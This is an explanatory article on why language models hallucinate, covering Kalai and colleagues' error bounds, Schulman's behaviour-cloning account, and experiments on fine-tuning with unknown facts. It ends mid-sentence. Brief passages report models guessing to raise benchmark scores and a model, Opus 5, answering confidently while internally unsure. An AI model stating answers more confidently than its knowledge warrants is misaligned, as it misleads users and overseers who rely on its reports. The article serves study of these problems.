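# Checking generated training data against model knowledge to reduce hallucination

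## Why aligned language models still state falsehoods, and how this is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are aligned language models, meaning they have been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Aligned models still hallucinate, which means they fluently state things that are false or that no source supports. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations more narrowly as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true", which leaves out statements that are merely unsupported.

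Aligned language models may hallucinate partly because of the text used to train them as assistants. People write some of this text and other language models write much of the rest. Because the text contains mistakes, an obvious remedy is to check it before training. The check can test whether each statement is true, or whether the model being trained already contains that fact. These two checks can give different results, and whether either reduces hallucination depends on why aligned models hallucinate.

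### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each next token in a vast collection of text more probable. The result is a base model. What it can state from its weights alone, without consulting a document, is its parametric knowledge. The collection includes encyclopedia entries on Lise Meitner, physics textbooks and perhaps an obituary, so the base model can complete many sentences about her correctly. But it does not reliably answer questions. Given the prompt "Tell me about Lise Meitner," it might continue with another exam question, because such prompts often come in lists.

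Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to state facts whether or not it knows them. Suppose a person or a stronger model writes this response to a prompt: "Lise Meitner was a physicist born in Vienna. She explained nuclear fission with Otto Frisch, and she is buried in the village of Bramley in Hampshire." Every statement in it is true, and training raises the probability of each token given the prompt. But the procedure doesn't check whether the base model had learned where Meitner is buried, so training raises the probability of "Bramley" just as it does that of "Vienna".

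In preference training, a rater picks the better-seeming of two responses, and training makes that response more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose the model produces two responses about Meitner, a short correct one and a longer one that adds that she won the Nobel Prize in 1944. She never won it; the 1944 chemistry prize went to her collaborator Otto Hahn alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses such pairs to update the model's weights directly. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict raters' choices, then trains the language model to score well with it. With either method, a rater who does not look up the Nobel Prize may well reward the falsehood.

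### Errors from perfect text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proved that a well-trained base model should produce errors even if every sentence in its pretraining text were true, and gave a lower bound on how many errors to expect.

Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to look at a finished statement and decide whether it is valid. Split all plausible strings into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Build a test in which half the items are real training text and half are errors picked uniformly from $E$. Any base model doubles as a classifier for this test: accept a string if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise reject it. Write $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the classifier's error rate. Then

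$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and the share of real training text that falls among them.

Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of training text it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of training text rejected equals, to within $\delta$, the total probability that the model assigns to rejected strings. The probability of the rejected strings that are errors counts towards $\text{err}$. The rejected strings that are valid each have a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so their total is at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these terms gives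 the bound.

Language models tend to state falsehoods when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and no pattern tells them apart. Birthdays are the standard example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

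How often a model should fail on such facts depends on how often the facts recur in its training text. Einstein's birthday turns up again and again; a private person's may turn up once, in an obituary. Facts that appear exactly once also give an estimate of how many never appeared at all, a statistical trick that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of your draws from a jar produced a colour that you saw only that one time, the next draw has about a one-in-five chance of producing a colour you have not seen. Kalai and colleagues accordingly define the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of prompts that occur exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. For facts without any pattern they show that, with probability at least 99%,

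$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. Put in a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration. The corrections take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the model must err at least 18% of the time. With ten thousand examples the third term alone comes to 90 points and the bound is empty. So this is a result about large collections. There it is close to tight, since Kalai and colleagues also exhibit a calibrated algorithm that, on the same hundred million examples, errs at most 20.1% of the time.

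The argument depends heavily on $\delta$, which measures miscalibration. A program that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does a lookup table that declines every question outside its list. Both are badly calibrated to the training text, which usually gives a date where one is expected. Pretraining drives $\delta$ towards zero because, if scaling the probabilities of the accepted strings up or down would fit the text better, further training would make that change. Later training does not push $\delta$ towards zero in this way. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

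*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relays a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. For any given model, the proof constructs a "ground truth" function that differs from the model's output on at least one input. But it assumes that each question has a single correct output and counts anything else as hallucination, including an honest "I don't know". The theorem therefore does not cover the case people care about, in which abstaining is not an error.

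The bound also applies only to arbitrary facts that can each be written in one way. It classifies a response as either containing an error or not, so a biography with one error counts the same as a biography with ten. The result builds on an earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not include prompts or "I don't know" responses. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of this earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, though a further assumption about how probabilities spread over those statements removes the dependence on size. Models can also make errors when no fact is missing. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

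Models copy falsehoods from their training data, which Kalai and colleagues list as a separate cause of error ("garbage in, garbage out") but do not model. Removing the falsehoods removes that cause, but the errors on rare facts remain because the theorem's proof already assumes perfect text.

### What alignment rewards

Alignment should teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, if abstaining is possible in principle. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while an abstention scores 0, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench,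 gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the test's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected score from answering is $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

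The arithmetic is sound. It is less certain that developers train and select models to do well on these tests, strongly enough to explain how finished assistants behave. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". A tally of ten benchmarks shows how graders score answers, but not how much the scoring shapes a model.

Another account traces the problem to supervised fine-tuning itself. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented it in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder's report of the talk, he described a base model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that produces answers from that graph. Training a model to imitate an expert's responses in this way is called behaviour cloning. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the answer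 "sci-fi" is already in the graph, the model learns to report what is there. If the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to make up confident answers, even though the training answer is correct.

The argument assumes that the base model has a usable internal distinction between facts it has and facts it lacks, that fine-tuning mostly teaches a manner of answering rather than the facts themselves, and that whoever writes the answers has knowledge the model lacks. The Alignment Forum post *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* rests on the last assumption, which applies equally when the writer is a larger model. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, following Alpaca's recipe, would pick up its readiness to answer without its knowledge, and would hallucinate more.

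Schulman proposed that fine-tuning data should include examples of expressing uncertainty and challenging false premises, and that reinforcement learning should then teach the model when to do so. The proposed mechanism was appealing, but in 2023 all of this was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured the size of the effect. Later experiments directly tested the effect of unknown facts. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that examples containing such facts are crucial in shaping a model's errors, though the mechanism is still open to debate.

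Another possible explanation is that raters tend to prefer fuller answers, so preference training makes responses longer, which leaves room for more mistakes. If each claim has the same probability of being true, doubling the number of claims doubles the expected number of false ones but doesn't change their expected share. The share rises only if the model is less likely to get the added claims right. This is plausible, since responses tend to open with the best-known facts. If the first five claims about a person are each 90% likely to be true and the next five only 60%, the expected share of true claims drops from 90% to 75%, and the expected number of false ones rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

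The length argument also assumes that raters miss the extra errors or do not mind them much. Schulman's account of OpenAI's practice in 2023 partly supports this assumption. Raters sometimes lacked the information to verify a statement, and the reward model learned only which of two answers people preferred, with no effective signal of how much more correct the better one was. RLHF thus rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". A rater who checked every claim could reverse the incentive, so the length argument applies to rewards given without careful checking, not to preference training in general.

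### True is not the same as known

Copying falsehoods is a problem of false training text, whereas behaviour cloning is a problem of training text that states things the model did not already know. To separate the two, it helps to break text into claims, which are short statements that can be checked individually, and to sort each claim by whether it is true and whether the base model knows it. A claim is known if the base model can reliably produce or recognise it under a stated test, such as giving it in nine out of ten sampled answers. The table sorts four claims this way for an imaginary small base model.

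| | Known to the base model | Unknown to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Lise Meitner was born in Vienna. | Lise Meitner lies buried in Bramley, Hampshire. |
| **False** | Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school. | Lise Meitner lies buried in Graz. |

Calling the Einstein myth "known" departs from ordinary English, because here the word means only that the model reliably produces the claim, as it would after pretraining on a thousand pages that repeat the story. A claim's row is the same for every model, but its column depends on the model and the test. A larger model might well reliably produce the Bramley fact, and a stricter test might move Vienna into the right-hand column.

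External verification checks a claim against an outside source, such as a document or search result, while internal verification checks it against the model's own knowledge. Internal methods include asking the model whether the claim is true, sampling many answers to the same question and checking whether they agree, measuring the probability the model assigns to the claim's tokens, and training a small classifier on the model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers).

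A perfect external check used to filter training text would keep the claims in the top row of the table, and a perfect internal check would keep those in the left column. The two checks agree on the Vienna and Graz claims. But only the external check keeps the Bramley claim, which on Schulman's account teaches the model to bluff, and only the internal check keeps the Einstein myth. Only training experiments can show which of these errors does more harm.

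### Scoring a response claim by claim

Those experiments need a measure of hallucination, and a single right-or-wrong verdict is too coarse for long answers. Researchers usually split a response into claims, find evidence for each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and calculate the share of claims that are supported. The average of this share over many prompts is the model's factuality. A second measure, coverage, is the number of supported claims the model gives.

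FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this procedure standard. It prompts models to write biographies and uses Wikipedia as evidence. WildHallucinations (WildHalu), released in 2024, prompts models about people, places and things that came up in real conversations between users and chatbots. Many of these topics have no Wikipedia page, so WildHalu draws its evidence from the wider web.

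A response's score is the percentage of its claims that have support, and a model's score is the average over all prompts. For example, a model asked about Meitner might write that she was a physicist, was born in Vienna, worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin, explained fission with Otto Frisch, and won the Nobel Prize in 1944. Every claim except the Nobel Prize has support, so the response scores 80%. Asked about Adam Kalai, the model might write that he is a computer scientist, works at OpenAI, has a doctorate from Harvard, received it in 2005, and wrote a dissertation titled "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". DeepSeek's model gave Kalai and colleagues those last three claims, but his actual dissertation has a different title and was written at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Two of the five claims have support, so this response scores 40%, and the average over both prompts is 60%.

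Now change the model's behaviour without giving it a single new fact.

| Behaviour | Average over answered prompts | Average if a refusal scores zero | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both in full | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| Refuses the question about Kalai | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| Gives only the first two claims on each | 100% | 100% | 4 |

A refusal, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know, can raise or lower the score depending on how the metric counts refusals. FActScore in its original form averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so a model can raise its score by refusing the hard ones. Short answers raise the score however refusals are counted. Refusals and short answers may be what a user wants from a model that lacks the facts, but a rise in factuality is hard to interpret unless coverage is reported with it.

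The averaging method also affects the score. If the model shortens only the Meitner answer to two safe claims, averaging the two responses' scores gives 70%, while pooling all seven claims gives 57%.

Then there is the verifier, which in practice is usually another language model with retrieved text. Suppose it wrongly rejects a fraction $a$ of the supported claims and wrongly accepts a fraction $b$ of the unsupported ones. A model with true factuality $F$ then receives the score

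$$F(1-a) + (1-F)\,b .$$

If the verifier's error rates are $a$ = 10% and $b$ = 20%, a model with a true score of 60% gets a measured score of 62%, which makes the verifier look excellent. But a model with a true score of 90% gets a measured score of 83%. The errors multiply every difference between models by $1-a-b$, which is 0.7 here, so the real difference of 30 points shrinks to 21.

Verifier errors are worse when they are uneven across topics. Wikipedia has less evidence about obscure topics, so a verifier that relies on it will reject true claims about them as unsupported more often than true claims about famous ones. A training method that merely steers a model towards famous facts would then appear to make it more truthful.

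### Rates in current models

The newest models still hallucinate, and the scores that developers publish for them need careful reading. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of the evaluation scores for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. A disclaimer on OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they describe the model at its best setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. Scores reported this way are a poor basis for comparing models from different developers.

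Results that list abstentions separately are more informative because readers can calculate the error rate both across all questions and among the questions answered. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a deliberately hard test in twelve languages, with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the questions were collected. Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the models compared, and chose "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% were correct answers, then about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

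Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the older Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources. As a result, it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also reported finding "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Opus 5, answered confidently even though it was internally unsure.

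## Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know: the controlled question-answering experiment

If Schulman was right, fine-tuning a model on more facts it does not know should make it hallucinate more, even if the facts are all true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. Their result became the main reason for filtering training data by what a model knows. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models say they applied this idea to their instruction data.

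### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues used closed-book questions, which test only the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions, such as "Where was [person] born?", built from entries in the open database Wikidata. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-M, a base model from Google, on twelve kinds of question and kept seven other kinds, such as who wrote a book or founded a company, for a separate test. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

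Before training, the researchers had to find out which of about 80,000 facts PaLM 2-M already knew. Their procedure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts each question to the base model 170 times. A base model does not reliably answer a bare question, so each prompt first shows four solved questions of the same kind. The choice of those four affects the answer, so the researchers drew ten different sets. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly at random.

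| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind. |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda. |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | Scott McGrew is a journalist. |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Benedict is in Hubbard County. |

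For example, the model is asked what Scott McGrew, a journalist, does for a living. Each prompt first lists four other people with their occupations, which might include Nicolas Roeg, film director. The ten greedy answers include "film director" and "actor" but not "journalist", which rules out HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown. The sampled answers include "musician" but also "journalist", so the fact is WeaklyKnown. If all 160 sampled answers had been wrong, it would have been Unknown.

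One correct answer in 170 is enough for a fact to count as known. A model can get that by guessing a common occupation such as journalist, so some WeaklyKnown facts are probably lucky guesses. The Unknown label is more reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, no model in the main comparison answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a check that needs less computation, in which they showed the model the correct answer and asked whether it was true. When they set this check to label the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model could still answer many more of those questions than of the ones in the original Unknown category.

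About a third of the facts were Unknown, and about a quarter each were HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown.

### What unknown facts did to accuracy

Every training set had 6,142 questions with the same mix of question types, and only the share of Unknown facts varied. Gekhman and colleagues trained each model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), by which point it answered every training question correctly. They call this convergence. They also recorded each model's accuracy at early stopping, the epoch when it did best on a separate set of development questions. This usually came after five to ten epochs.

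The experiment measured hallucination through test accuracy. No subject or answer in the test set appeared in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning could not supply the missing facts. If one fine-tuned model scores below another, the difference must therefore come almost entirely from questions the base model could already answer. A hallucination here is a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning.

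The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, a model had learned most of the Known training facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its test accuracy fell. With half the training facts Unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. With all of them Unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. In that case, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the model had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

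A larger share of unknown facts in a fixed-size set also means fewer known ones, which could explain lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown facts from each set and trained on what was left. This made almost no difference to accuracy at early stopping. At convergence, the smaller, filtered sets gave higher accuracy, and the advantage grew with the share of unknown facts deleted. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy from the extra epochs.

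They then fitted a linear formula to the results from all epochs and training sets:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. When half the set is Unknown, the formula predicts that learning that entire half will lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). It is less accurate for a fully learned, all-Unknown set, where it predicts 28.6% and the true figure was 25.8%. The number of Unknown facts learned also rises with training time, so the coefficient alone cannot show that learning those facts causes the drop in accuracy. The deletion test is better evidence,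 because equally long training on Known facts did little harm to accuracy.

Accuracy also fell on the seven kinds of question left out of training, so training a model on where obscure places are can make it worse at naming who founded a company. The coefficients for these questions were smaller, at 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones, and the largest drop was about 6 points instead of 14.

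### A strict filter can be worse than none

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best training set contains only facts the model knows perfectly. They built training sets of equal size, each drawn from a single category, and compared them with a set that kept the natural mix of categories.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, convergence | MaybeKnown test questions, early stopping |
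|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

Training on HighlyKnown facts alone gave lower accuracy than training on the unfiltered mix, even at convergence. The model did worse on questions it could answer only some of the time, where fine-tuning can improve accuracy most. Training on MaybeKnown facts instead raised accuracy on those questions by almost ten points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown questions (98.4%, compared with 98.7%).

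A filter should therefore remove facts that the model never produces and keep those it produces unreliably. Requiring nine correct answers out of ten, for instance, would remove most of the MaybeKnown facts. A strict filter also shrinks the dataset, which the table does not show because the compared sets are all the same size. Keeping only HighlyKnown facts would discard about three quarters of this dataset.

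The gain from even a well-chosen filter depends on how long training lasts. The MaybeKnown set beat the natural mix by only 0.1 points at early stopping and by 1.4 at convergence. Early stopping takes no extra work, so it looks like the better remedy on these numbers, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that real instruction data combine many tasks, and no single stopping point is best for all of them.

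### Changing the answer instead of removing the question

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". For the half-unknown set, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% at early stopping and stayed there at convergence. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

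Kang and colleagues help explain why the replacement works. They proposed that a model cannot easily learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns the general kind of answer that goes with them and gives that kind of answer when a new question is unfamiliar. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

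On TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, the researchers labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model then gave that answer more often on less familiar test questions. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So abstention examples teach a model to recognize what it doesn't know only if someone first tests what it knows.

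Kang and colleagues explain what a model does with questions it cannot answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured damage to answers it already had. A model could show the first effect without the second. Kang and colleagues also leave open how models treat partly familiar questions, which include those about MaybeKnown facts.

### Facts seen in pretraining but poorly learned

Fine-tuning on facts can harm accuracy even when the model has already seen them in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, simulated pretraining with a small artificial language and included every fine-tuning fact in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the rarest facts gave accuracy about 10 points lower than fine-tuning on the most common ones. The gap shrank with more pretraining, as the model stored the rare facts more firmly.

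They then ran a controlled test on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Both training sets contained questions about countries, sports and occupations, and the only answers were USA, soccer and actor. One set used popular subjects, such as the actress Vanessa Angel, and the other used obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. On test questions with other answers, the model scored 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the one trained on obscure subjects did worse on the less popular ones.

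Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. A model can answer a question about Wallock's occupation from what it has stored about Wallock, or ignore the name and give a common occupation. If its knowledge of Wallock is weak, training on the answer "actor" mostly strengthens the shortcut, which then overrides knowledge of other people. They proved that this can happen in a single-layer transformer (the standard design for language models). Consistent with this, they found that the Llama model gave less weight to the subject's name after training on obscure subjects.

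On history questions from MMLU, training on the more familiar half of the data gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the whole set and 55.6% for the less familiar half. This does not necessarily conflict with the result that HighlyKnown facts are not the best training data, because half a dataset is a much looser selection than SliCK's top category and probably includes many facts that would count as MaybeKnown under SliCK. On two other question sets, training on a randomly chosen half did only slightly worse than training on the most popular half. Much of the harm seems to come from training sets with too few well-known facts to counteract the shortcut.

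### Which kinds of fact and question suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied where fine-tuning on unknown facts causes hallucinations. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. Through further pretraining, they taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of them, then used half of these people for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 remained unknown to the model. With this setup, the researchers could be almost certain what the model had seen, which SliCK can only estimate.

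Replacing one type of fact in the fine-tuning data with unknown examples reduced accuracy on that type by more than half. Accuracy fell from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. Accuracy on other types of fact about the invented people hardly changed, because the training data still included known examples of them. It included no such examples for real-world questions, where accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

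Known examples of the same question type also protect accuracy. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one type with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually until unknown facts dominated if they kept the remaining known facts of that type, but it collapsed even with few unknown facts if they removed them. Some of this collapse may be due to the model having fewer examples of that type to train on. Even so, the overall share of unknown facts is a poor guide to risk, because a dataset of 95% known facts can still do damage if the other 5% are the only examples of their type.

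The researchers also put unknown facts into reasoning exercises, such as working out the tenth anniversary of someone's death. Accuracy on that exercise fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, while accuracy on most other exercises barely changed. How much the drop spread to other tasks depended more on wording than on meaning. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original exercises, by 16.6% on exercises with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on exercises with the same meaning in different words.

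These results cast doubt on early stopping as a remedy. After one epoch, accuracy on the affected type had already fallen by about 52% of its original value, and by about 74% in a model with 32 billion parameters. One reason for the large drop may be that the test facts had been added to the model recently and were easily lost. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the drop was smaller but still large, at 37%. The order of training also matters. When Dang and colleagues trained on the known facts last, with those facts making up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

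Invented people are also an unusual kind of new knowledge, because a model usually has some information about the person named in a training example and lacks only the particular fact. Gekhman and colleagues had rejected fake facts for their own experiment for this reason.

### How far the results reach

The original experiment used one model, but the effect does not seem limited to that model, since it also appears in the Qwen and Llama models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates the setup and reinterprets the damage as forgetting.

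The result is harder to extend to ordinary assistant training because SliCK compares short answers with a single reference answer, whereas a biography contains dozens of claims that a model could word in many ways. Gekhman and colleagues say that filtering still needs testing on long responses, and other researchers have since tried it on open-ended instruction data.

The question-answering experiments also used correct training answers, with those about the invented people correct by construction. They therefore compare true facts a model knows with true facts it does not know, and do not measure the harm from a familiar falsehood such as the Einstein myth.

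## Why unfamiliar facts do damage, and whether they must be removed

Deleting unknown facts from the training data protects a model's existing knowledge, but it also removes true information that a developer may want the model to learn. Whether deletion is necessary depends on how the damage occurs. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Guy Kaplan, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt Gekhman's experiment to investigate this.

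In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, classified with SliCK. To measure forgetting, they held out other facts that the base model reliably knew. As in Gekhman's experiment, a wrong answer about one of these counts as a hallucination.

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points less accurate when trained with unknown facts than when trained only on known facts.

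Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% with unknown facts in training, but only to about 60% without them. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy from about 16% to under 5%, while the mixed training set left it at about 14%. A filter that keeps only what the model knows perfectly may therefore make the model worse at recalling facts it knows weakly.

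### Three explanations and a test with invented names

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the damage unfamiliar facts do. The first, Schulman's behaviour-cloning account, is that training teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. They took this to predict that unknown facts do similar damage whatever they are about. The second is limited capacity, in which case new facts push out old ones and the damage should depend on the number of new facts. The third is interference. A model represents similar entities in similar ways, so changing its answer about one may change its answers about others.

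To separate these, the researchers taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question wording and the countries were the same in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts. Learning a million facts with city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. With identifiers, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale, from a thousand facts to a million.

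They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a city-like name with fragments of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 new facts |
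|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since a million identifiers should use about as much capacity as a million city-like names. It is weaker evidence against behaviour cloning. A model could learn to make up answers only about strings that begin with "Loc_", and that habit need not spread to questions about Milan. The habit should spread more when the invented names look more like cities, so behaviour cloning would also produce the pattern in the table.

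Measurements inside the model favour interference as the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of held-out places moved during training. In all runs they shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. The shift stopped there in runs with identifiers, but continued to about 11% in runs with city-like names. The held-out places also moved relative to one another, so the new facts had not simply pushed them all in one direction.

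### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simplified mathematical picture of how a network stores facts. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a single matrix $W$, which adds up one term for every stored fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x .$$

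Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ when someone asks about $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles, Milan's key would pick out only the term for Milan. Real keys overlap, so the terms for other places also affect the score.

A training step on the new fact "Bergadena is in Greece" adds a term to $W$. This changes the score of each country $y$ for Milan by

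$$\delta_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The vector $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer about Bergadena, so $u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}$ points from the model's current average answer towards the correct one, Greece. The first pair of angle brackets measures how much a move in that direction favours country $y$, and is normally largest for Greece. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change carries over to Milan.

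Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and that a training step would add 1 to Greece's score if the keys overlapped completely. With an overlap of 0.7, three facts like the one about Bergadena raise Greece to 5.1, and the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.02, the same error would take more than a hundred such facts.

In the experiment the new facts name many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. What is left behaves like a random sum, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of facts. For a stored fact $h$, this gives

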